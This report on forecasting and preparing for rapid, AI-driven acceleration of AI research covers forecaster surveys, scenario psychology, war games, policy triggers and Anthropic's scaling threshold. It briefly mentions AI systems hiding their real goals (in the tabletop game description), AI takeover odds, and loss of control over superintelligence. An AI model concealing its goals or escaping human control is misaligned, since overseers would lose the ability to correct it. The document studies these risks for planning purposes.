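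The last period that counts runs from January 2027 to December 2028. If progress starts that period at twice the old rate and speeds up steadily, it must reach four times the old rate by the end to average three times the old rate. METR's 2026 estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is therefore compatible with either answer, especially since it covers one company and uses a later baseline.

METR also asked how the forecasters would react to new evidence. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would barely move, to 20.5%. Strong results on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would change the forecasts little, because many participants already expected them. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration would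 be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The two groups disagreed more about the consequences. The questions covered disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every such event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. The experts mostly thought a threefold acceleration implied human-level AI, which they expected to transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed that it implied human-level AI and thought physical obstacles and human intervention would limit the effects. The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, and some of their forecasts differed by several orders of magnitude.

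### Close observers in late 2026

People who follow AI research closely were no nearer to agreement a year later. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Patel describes superintelligence as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano thought the risk of AI actually taking over within the year was closer to 10% than 1%.

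Later that month Daniel Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave it a 10% to 20% chance, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field will follow by 2030. His evidence includes METR's report and the rapid growth in AI use inside the companies, but he was especially impressed by AI's progress in mathematics.

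Ramez Naam, a technology writer with a good record of forecasting solar power, made the opposite case in September, before METR's report came out. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology has. He concedes that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

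### Where the disagreements come from

The forecasts disagree less than they appear to once they are converted to the same period. If Christiano's one-in-three chance applied to every year, it would imply a chance of about 58% by the end of 2028, which is consistent with Kokotajlo's "over 50%". Erdil's upper figure of 20% is equivalent to about 10% a year. These conversions treat "superintelligence" and "more competent than any human expert" as the same thing, and assume a constant yearly chance.

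Differences in definition explain much less of the gap between these men and the survey panel. The panel's milestone excludes physical work and requires AI to beat only a very good professional, so AI should reach it before superintelligence. Yet the experts' answers imply only a 20% chance that this will happen by 2039. However, they answered in the spring, before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report. Sarma and colleagues also find that definitions settle only some disputes, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions.

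Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ most in how strongly they believe that better software alone, with a fixed stock of computers, could produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. Evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong would close the gap, taking Erdil from 20% to an even chance. Both men thought the gap fairly small and agreed that even Erdil's odds call for a serious plan.

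Naam's calculation also depends on a model. If the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, its present strength is 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues got about 0.56 from Anthropic engineers' reports, though they thought this was too high. If the two calculations measure the same thing, both put the loop below the threshold, but they differ greatly on how much stronger it would have to become.

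Toby Ord and Patel disagree about how to weigh the same facts about AI in mathematics. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He argues that AI research needs it even less than mathematics does, because developers care whether a change makes training more efficient, whatever the theory behind it. A persistent system that combines known ideas could therefore make a lot of progress. The comparison is weaker where testing an idea requires a large training run, since an AI can check many proofs with the compute used for one such run.

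*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a similar split at a workshop on automating AI research. Some observers see companies' growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools. More data of the same kind won't settle the disagreement unless both sides first say which results would surprise them.

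### Whether a good record carries over

There is little evidence that the people who best predict next year's benchmarks also have the best idea of how a takeoff would go. In the survey about 2025, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse than people who expected it later, but chance could easily explain the difference. Someone can predict benchmark scores accurately and still think that benchmarks are a poor measure of how close full automation is. The 2022 tournament likewise showed no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and views about long-term risk.

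Even within a single year, accuracy on one subject didn't carry over to another. In the same survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was within a percentage point of the actual result, while the median forecast for revenue was only about half the true figure.

A forecasting habit that works well in ordinary times would also lead to large errors in a takeoff. Todd says many of his forecasts were too slow because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speedup would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. If someone always predicts next year's pace by averaging the last two years, the forecast is exactly right while the pace is steady. But if the pace doubles every year, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, the forecasts for the last two years are 1.5 and 3, each only 37.5% of the true pace. A forecaster could score very well for years without discovering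 this error. Always extrapolating the latest acceleration would avoid it, but would overshoot as soon as the acceleration stopped.

Questions about takeoff pace are also conditional, such as how fast progress will go if AI takes over AI research. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well these forecasters do on conditional and other unusual questions. Researchers could easily use them to answer thousands of questions about a takeoff, but couldn't yet score the answers that depend on one having begun.

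## Experiments and exercises on thinking with scenarios

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of a forecast of how a takeoff would go, so many people form their expectations from a detailed story such as *AI 2027*. Psychologists have studied how such stories affect judgement since the early 1980s. Their experiments are few and concern subjects such as superpower diplomacy, freight and fisheries, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork. The experiments suggest that scenarios are a poor way to estimate probabilities but can help people choose better plans.

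### How a cause makes an event seem likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability both that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second probability can't be higher, because relations are suspended in every future where both things happen. But the second group's average estimate was more than three times the first group's. Tversky and Kahneman published this result in 1983, along with similar ones.

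| Event in 1983 | Who judged it | Average estimate for the event alone | Average estimate with a cause added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superpowers suspend relations (cause: invasion of Poland) | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls 30% (cause: a jump in prices) | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America (cause: a Californian earthquake) | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

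Each person saw only one version, so nobody gave two contradictory answers. A forecaster who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a crisis that the other group overlooked. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* makes the related argument that people usually treat such descriptions as a chance to learn something. In its experiments, the effect shrank when participants had less to be uncertain about.

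Learning can't be the whole explanation, though, because someone who discovers a new route to a crisis should raise their estimate of the crisis's overall probability by at least as much as their estimate for that route. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, the same 147 students estimated both what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second figure was higher than the first for 65% of the students.

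A change of wording prevented many of these errors. When students estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake, and 11% did if they also estimated how many were over 55. A reader of a takeoff scenario could likewise imagine 100 possible futures and count those in which AI takes over most AI research, then those in which China also steals the model weights. The second number can't exceed the first, however convincing the theft seems.

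### Branches that add up to more than one

Imagining many scenarios can distort people's judgment, as can being captured by one. In experiments described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on Canada and Japan to judge broad possibilities, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada, and to work through many ways each could come about. As the experts imagined more ways, their probabilities rose until those for mutually exclusive outcomes summed to more than one. Experts who drew on many ideas were more prone to this than those committed to a single big theory, although the first group usually forecast better.

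An invented example shows how this could distort a takeoff forecast. A forecaster gives a fast takeoff before 2030 a 30% chance and its absence 70%. They then imagine four separate routes to a takeoff, find each fairly convincing, and give each 15%. The routes add up to 60%, which brings the total to 130% with the original 70%. Dividing every number by 1.3 makes the total 100% again, but the takeoff now has a 46% chance. It gained 16 percentage points only because the forecaster split it into separate routes. Listing four ways for progress to stall instead would have lowered the estimate.

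Tetlock later helped test whether training could prevent such errors. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of scenario training, the same amount of probability training, or neither. The scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees, but also warned them against incoherent stories, overpredicting change and probabilities that sum to more than one. The probability training taught them to look for similar past cases and average several estimates.

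Scenario training improved accuracy slightly, and probability training improved it slightly more. In the first week of a question, people working alone had an average error of 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale from 0 to 2. The questions stayed open for about three months on average. Many had close precedents, but a takeoff has none, so the advantage of looking for past cases may not carry over.

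### Do scenarios make people less sure?

Advocates of scenario planning often recommend it as a cure for overconfidence. In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker asked business students for a best guess about something like a profit margin, and for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. People usually make such ranges too narrow. After working with scenarios, the students widened theirs. Schoemaker proposed that detailed stories made extreme outcomes seem more likely than they should, and that this bias offset the students' overconfidence.

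In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 participants read zero, one or two scenarios, then forecast quantities such as world population over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and two conflicting scenarios raised confidence as much as one did.

The two results may conflict less than they seem, because the width of a range and confidence in it are different things. Suppose someone expects a population of 9 to 10 billion, then reads about a baby boom and a collapse in births, and changes the range to 7 to 12 billion. They may be more confident in the new range because they now have a reason for each end. Kuhn and Sniezek measured the two separately and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect how uncertain people were about the quantity itself. The experiments also differed in design. Schoemaker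 had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges just because they were thinking about the question a second time. His students also knew more about their subject than Kuhn and Sniezek's psychology students did.

A second scenario doesn't necessarily balance the first. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people forecasting from one scenario made more extreme forecasts, and were more confident in them, when they had also seen an opposite scenario. Pairing an explosive takeoff scenario with a gradual one could therefore push readers' expectations for each further apart.

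Experienced planners showed neither effect. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes day-long workshops for American transport agencies, in which executives and officials judged real projects such as highways and ports over a 30-year horizon. At one port, working through several scenarios changed almost 70% of their judgements, but average confidence was 81% before and after. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report that their own experiment also did not reproduce the effect Schoemaker proposed. They add that experiments on scenario planning are extremely rare, so there is little data on either side of this dispute.

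The instructions given to scenario writers matter too. Planners often ask for the most extreme outcomes that are still "plausible", hoping to go beyond what people consider probable. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) gave 264 people with degrees the August 2021 figures for monthly Covid deaths in England and the median UK house price. Each person gave a high and a low value for deaths six months later and for the house price a year later. Some were asked for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones.

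The gap between people's high and low values for house prices averaged £66,000 to £85,000 when they were asked for "probable" values, £83,000 to £100,000 for "plausible" ones and £174,000 to £213,000 for "surprising" ones. The averages varied with how complicated a diagram of causes people saw. Asking for "plausible" rather than "probable" values therefore widened the ranges only a little. The experiment didn't test whether wider ranges were more accurate, and asking for surprises could easily make a range too wide. But a team that wants its AI scenarios to cover strange events, as Lifland wishes *AI 2027* had done, should probably ask for them explicitly.

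### Effects on decisions

Scenarios look more useful when researchers examine what people choose. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. A computer tool presented the uncertainty to some of them as scenarios and to others as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which performed well across the whole range of futures. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

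Two other experiments found benefits from scenario planning. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) studied the framing bias, which leads people to choose differently when the same facts are presented as gains rather than losses. Among 252 management students, scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated that quality themselves. *Overcoming strategic persistence* used a business simulation in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Working through several scenarios strengthened their belief in a new strategy, which helped them abandon one that had stopped working.

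Phadnis and his co-authors saw a similar shift among 27 experts at a federal transport agency, who chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards. Scenarios may not explain the whole change, because there was no control group and the experts had also spent a day discussing the subject with colleagues. The 351 answers also came from only 27 people, so they are weaker evidence than 351 independent answers would be.

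The same workshops showed a danger in using only one scenario. In the morning, each expert worked with a single scenario, assigned at random within each type of organisation. When experts then changed their minds about a project that their group had found useful in that scenario, 63% of the changes favoured the project, compared with 47% across all projects. Yet they were judging whether the agency should build the project at all, and their scenario was only one of several possible futures. An official who has studied only *AI 2027* may likewise come to favour policies that suit that scenario. People who were already certain changed their minds less often, revising 37% of their judgements at the port, about half the overall rate.

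### War games about rapid AI progress

In a tabletop exercise, people take roles in a scenario and can change its course, while a facilitator decides the results of their actions. Kokotajlo's group developed one while writing *AI 2027*. About a dozen people spend several hours playing the American president, the heads of AI companies, China's leaders and the AI systems. The game starts partway through the story, when AI already does much of the research. In each turn the players negotiate, announce what they will do and learn the results. Whoever plays the AI knows its real goals, which the others must infer from its behaviour.

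Intelligence Rising is an older game in which teams play governments and AI companies. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues published lessons from 43 games facilitated over four years. Races between teams repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. The interests of companies and governments clashed, cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could abruptly change a game's direction.

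These patterns are a useful list of things that could happen, but their frequency in games doesn't measure how likely they are in reality. Suppose 30 of 40 games end in a race. The players may have raced because the rules rewarded it, because they had read about AI races beforehand, or because losing a game has no real consequences. The facilitator's opinions also affect the results. If a facilitator gives every plan to control the AI a 30% chance and rolls dice, about 30% of the plans will work. Running another thousand games would estimate that 30% more precisely but provide no evidence that the facilitator chose the right number.

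A game can still expose a gap in preparation, and one game may be enough because people can check afterwards whether the gap is real. If the player acting as president orders a company to stop training a model and nobody at the table knows whether the president has that power, lawyers can look it up. The answer doesn't depend on how realistic the rest of the game was.

In 2019, American health officials ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic beginning in China. A draft report that October described confusion over which federal agency was in charge. Covid-19 appeared within months. The exercise had exposed a real weakness in the response, though it had given no indication that a pandemic was imminent.

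Games about AI can test for the same kinds of weakness. RAND has run exercises in which participants play senior national security officials facing an AI crisis. In one, they had to respond to cyberattacks without knowing whether the culprit was another government, a criminal group or an AI system acting on its own. The right response depends on who is responsible, so the exercise raises the question of who would investigate and how quickly. In 2024, the American cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry to rehearse an AI security incident, and it later published a playbook for sharing information during one.

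Slow decisions are harder to judge from a game, because players settle in minutes what real institutions might debate for weeks. That delay would matter much more in a takeoff. If AI progress were ten times as fast, a six-week review would see as much progress as 60 weeks did at the old rate. An exercise would measure the delay better if officials had to handle a realistic amount of paperwork and obtain real approvals, instead of just announcing a decision across the table.

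The evidence supports using scenarios to compare plans and find gaps, provided that people use several and include bad outcomes. It gives little support for using them to set probabilities. A planning group can protect its estimates by writing down probabilities for a few broad outcomes, and checking that they sum to one, before working through the scenarios. If someone later wants to raise one of the numbers, the others can ask what new fact might justify the change, since a vivid story alone doesn't.

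## Preparing when the pace is unknown

Some preparations for a takeoff take years, so governments can't wait for forecasters to agree on its pace. Planners call this situation deep uncertainty because experts can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities. A plan therefore can't rest on one forecast. Engineers face a milder version when they decide how high to build a sea wall that must last a century.

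One common method compares measures across many futures without first settling which future is most likely:

1. List the measures somebody could take.
2. Work out how each would perform in many different futures, including the unpleasant ones.
3. Adopt the measures that do tolerably well in most of them.
4. For measures that help in some futures but cost too much in others, choose a trigger, which is an observable reading, fixed in advance, that sets off a planned response.

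Planners often judge whether a choice is tolerable by its regret, the difference between its outcome and the best possible outcome in that future. Suppose a government can train AI inspectors now at a cost of 2, and would lose 20 in a fast takeoff without them. If it trains them and no takeoff comes, its regret is 2. If it waits and a fast takeoff comes, its regret is 18, the 20 it lost minus the 2 it would have spent. A planner who wants to keep the worst regret small will train the inspectors, without having to estimate the probability of a fast takeoff.

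A planner who does use probabilities should do the training if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 2/20, or 10%. Kokotajlo's odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 are far above that, and Erdil's estimate of 10% to 20% is mostly above it too. Both could therefore support the training without settling their disagreement.

The method's weak point is the choice of futures. Anyone can justify an extreme measure by adding a future in which not taking it leads to a loss of 10,000. Planners therefore have to argue about which futures belong on the list, and in doing so they repeat some of the dispute about probabilities.

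### How much warning a doubled pace would give

A trigger is useful only if there is time to respond after it goes off. The growth equations give a rough idea of how much time that might be. In the standard model the pace is proportional to A^ε, so when it reaches *m* times its starting value, the time left before an *M*-fold gain is

time left = (1/m − M^(−ε)) / (ε × g₀)

If the trigger is a doubled pace of software progress and the event to prepare for is a thousandfold gain in software, the warning time depends on *r*. With the settings of the earlier growth table, at *r* = 2 the pace doubles after 3.2 months and the gain is complete after 6.4, which leaves 3.2 months of warning. At *r* = 1.386 the pace doubles after 8.3 months, which leaves 7.2. At *r* = 1.1, where ε is 0.101, the pace doubles only when software is already about 960 times as good as at the start. The doubling and the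 thousandfold gain therefore arrive almost together, after about 32 months, and the trigger gives practically no warning.

The table applies this to three measures that a government might start when the trigger goes off. The lead times are invented, but the differences between them are realistic.

| Measure | Time needed | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1.386 | *r* = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly reports from AI companies to the government | 1 month | 2 months to spare | 6 months to spare | 1 month late |
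| A trained team of inspectors | 6 months | 3 months late | 1 month to spare | 6 months late |
| A way for rival countries to verify a pause | 24 months | 21 months late | 17 months late | 24 months late |

The main advantage of a trigger is that the government spends nothing if *r* is below 1, because the pace then never doubles through this loop.

The slowest of the three takeoffs gives the least warning because the pace rises so gradually at *r* = 1.1 that software must improve roughly a thousandfold before the pace doubles. A second trigger, based on how good the software is instead of how fast it is improving, would help. If the government acts when the pace has doubled or software is ten times as good as at the start, whichever comes first, the warning at *r* = 1.1 grows to 19 months and the warnings in the other two cases don't change. The inspectors would then be ready in two of the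 three cases.

Triggers of this kind don't help with verification. Even if verification work began on the model's first day, it would finish in time only at *r* = 1.1. To be ready at *r* = 2, it would have to begin nearly 18 months before that day. Any measure that takes longer than the shortest plausible warning has to start before the signal.

Governments can prepare early and still defer part of the cost, mainly by completing the slow steps of a response in advance. A legislature can pass the law that lets inspectors enter data centres, and an agency can hire and train them. The decision to send them can wait for the trigger, and the response then takes days.

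Real warnings would probably be shorter than these. If the trigger is a doubling in the pace of overall AI progress, and software supplied half of earlier progress, then software progress has to speed up threefold before the trigger goes off. That leaves 2.1 months of warning at *r* = 2 and 4.4 months at *r* = 1.386.

### Matching decisions to evidence

Sarma and colleagues recommend strategies that are flexible, adaptive, and robust. A flexible strategy lets planners pursue different objectives as circumstances change, an adaptive one lets them respond to developments nobody anticipated, and a robust one lets them absorb shocks. Sarma and colleagues consider flexibility and adaptiveness especially important when time may be short, because events could overtake even a sound fixed investment.

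They would also tie different decisions to different evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI can do, especially whether a new ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders. Policies for workers can respond to job losses and productivity changes as they appear. Investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines.

The advice about workers suits a slow takeoff better than a fast one. Employment statistics lag behind job losses, and retraining programmes take time to set up, so a government that waited for both might start helping people long after they lost their jobs. Emergency payments could work with less warning if an agency had already built the system to send them.

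Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers that should make planners rethink their longer timelines. The first is that AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and the second is that AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. The second is hard to measure. If AI writes nearly all of a company's code but chooses almost none of its research questions, its share of the work depends on whether the measure is tasks, hours or importance.

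AI companies have begun to publish figures that could show whether a trigger has been reached. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in AI's share of the research and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. If that is right, a trigger set at AI doing half of all research might be reached within months.

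Yearly assessments would be too slow to catch this. Sarma and colleagues suggest monitoring that resembles quantitative finance, where traders follow many imperfect signals and update as data arrive. More signals also mean more false alarms. If five independent readings each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. One way to handle this is to let a single reading trigger a minor response, such as an inspection, and to require several for a major one.

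The companies can best collect these figures, but each has reasons not to share them first, since rivals could learn from them and regulators or customers might react badly. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest sharing the figures through an industry agreement or a government-run arrangement. They also concede that if AI reaches human level in the next one to four years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, much of the preparation they describe may come too late.

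### What can be left to later AI

People could also leave some problems for AI to solve. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that once AI does as much research as people do, its research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, with a factor of ten coming from more efficient models and a factor of 2.5 from more computers. A problem that can wait a year could then get 25 times as much work, which is a good reason not to use scarce human time on it now.

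MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems need work before superintelligence arrives. AI may help people build new weapons before anyone has a superintelligence they can trust to defend against them. Some solutions also work only in advance. Countries can most easily agree to share the power of superintelligence before they know who will have it, because a country with a clear lead has little to gain by signing. Reforming slow institutions also has to start early, because it takes longer than a takeoff might last.

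To show how a tenfold acceleration would affect decisions, the two men imagine the last hundred years of history squeezed into ten. The United States would drop its first atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within a day would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

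A tenfold acceleration in technology would do more than make the same events happen sooner, because people wouldn't think or learn ten times faster too. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such an acceleration to a century in which technology advances as usual but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Good AI advisers would make up for some of the lost time, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

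Their proposals for work to begin now include:

- spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries
- keeping access to the best AI open to many parties
- removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI
- starting on the law for digital beings and for property claims in space.

The four-step method gives very different results for these preparations. Removing bad procurement rules is cheap and helps even if AI progress stalls. Chip factories take years to build, so a government that wants them in more countries has to begin long before any sign of a takeoff. Laws about property in space would be almost useless without a takeoff, but a few lawyers could draft them at very little cost.

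Some people would put all of this effort into alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, because other preparations, such as laws on space property, won't matter if developers lose control of a superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that solving alignment would still leave other dangers, such as whoever controls the AI using it to seize power. How to divide the effort depends on how likely each failure is, and people disagree about that as much as they do about pace.

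### Stress tests and resilience

The AI Futures Project recommends testing policies by "scenario scrutiny". Someone who favours a policy tries to write a plausible, step-by-step story in which a government adopts it and things go better as a result. This can reveal gaps in proposals that sound sensible. For "pause when AI becomes dangerous", for example, the writer has to specify who notices the danger, what evidence convinces the president, what China does the following week and how the pause ends. If the story works only because of a lucky coincidence, the policy needs more work. War games can reveal the same gaps, but one person can write a story in a few days.

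A story in which a policy succeeds proves little, because its author controls everything that happens. A policy fitted closely to *AI 2027* would also inherit that scenario's mistakes, including its overly late date for AI that finds serious security flaws at scale. It would be fairer to test the policy against several scenarios in which events happen in different orders, with one written by somebody who dislikes the policy.

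Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want preparations to depend even less on any one scenario. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods even when the technology is ready. They think governments should aim for resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source. They favour stronger defences in places that attackers already target, reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

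Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They expect such restrictions to fail as models become cheaper to build. They argue that in the meantime, restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure, since a flaw in one of the few permitted models would affect everyone who depends on it. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence could therefore do more damage than the danger they were meant to prevent.

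Most resilience measures pass the third step easily. A hospital with secure computers and working backups is better off in a fast takeoff, a slow one or none. But resilience depends on recovering from one shock, and learning from it, before the next arrives. A fast takeoff would leave less time between shocks, and some of the outcomes people fear, such as a permanent loss of control, would be irreversible. Governments can strengthen their defences without accepting that AI is a normal technology, but someone who gives a fast takeoff even a 10% chance has reason to want other measures too.

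Open models are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor value them for keeping power spread out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse also want many parties to have access to the best AI. But nobody can recall a published model, so if one later proves dangerous, it is too late to respond. Testing a policy against different possible futures can't resolve this conflict, because the same wide access that helps in one future causes harm in another.

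### Slowing down

Slowing AI development would make the other preparations easier, because less would depend on predicting the pace correctly. Suppose that, in the growth model, developers cap software progress at twice its starting rate. A thousandfold gain takes about 23 months at *r* = 2, 25 months at *r* = 1.386 and 32 months at *r* = 1.1. Without the cap, the times are 6, 16 and 32 months. The planner still doesn't know *r*, but the range of possible dates shrinks from 26 months to 9, because *r* has little effect once the pace can't rise.

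Support for slowing down has come from inside the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should keep open the option to slow or pause development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the frontier", a statement listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The statement asks countries to work together on the technology and rules they would need to control how fast AI advances. This is the slowest measure in the lead-time table, and the signatories want to start on it before anyone has decided to use it.

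In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. Amodei's first concern, according to Brinsa, was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

Critics say that slowing AI development would make patients wait longer for treatments that AI might have found, and that the wait would be longest if the danger turned out to be small. A country that slows alone may also lose its lead to one that doesn't, which is why Vinge expected laws against superhuman AI to fail. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* agrees with Anthropic that a warning is justified, but says the company understated both the risks and the "extraordinary barriers" to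 controlling the technology.

A badly designed pause could also make the pace less predictable. According to Forethought, training compute for notable models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If a pause stopped large training runs for a year but companies kept buying enough chips to sustain that growth, compute could jump about 4.5-fold between the last run before the pause and the first run after it. The jump could be smaller, because companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them. A pause that also limited chips would avoid most of the problem.

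Competition makes these preparations harder to start. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one, but was not slowing development broadly. A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one, so the decision limited some risks from outside use but did not necessarily affect the feedback loop.

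### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has a real trigger like the one the lead-time example assumes. Its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that AI's research caused the increase, rather than more compute or other inputs.

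A threshold based on pace fills a gap that METR found in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued there that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed about the risk but objected that the report overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the policy.

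In that report Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE noted that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR read a private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public learned only that the factor was below two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

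METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. The same week, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement was in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

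Anthropic could call the threshold unmet and METR could call it plausibly crossed on the same evidence. METR's central estimate of the ratio on Anthropic's capability index was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty above 1.9 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is about 40%. That figure covers only errors in the models' scores, and wider doubts about the index's scale make it less certain.

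The policy would be easier to apply if it stated how sure the company has to be. This evidence would have triggered a rule that required 25% confidence in a doubling, but not one that required 90%. As Cotra describes the conditions, the cause need only be plausible, but Anthropic must observe or expect the doubling itself. A lower threshold would also have helped. Almost all of METR's interval lies above 1.5, so there would have been little dispute that a threshold of 1.5 had been met. In the growth model, that threshold would also give more warning, about 4 months at *r* = 2 and 10 or 11 months in the two slower cases. But it would also cause more false alarms, since a new training method could raise the pace by half without any feedback loop.

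The baseline is also open to dispute, because "the fastest sustained rate" before AI helped much depends on how long a rate must last to count as sustained. A company could delay reaching the threshold by choosing a short burst of fast progress as its baseline, or reach it sooner by choosing a long average. Setting the baseline in advance as a number, such as 15 points a year on a named index, would remove that choice, at least until the index could no longer measure progress.

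The delay in reporting may matter more than the wording. If the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, outsiders did not learn that this was plausible until 16 weeks later. At *r* = 2, a doubled pace leaves about 14 weeks of warning, so all of it would have passed before anyone outside the company could act, although staff who read the private figures could have acted sooner. At *r* = 1.386, about half of the warning time would have remained.

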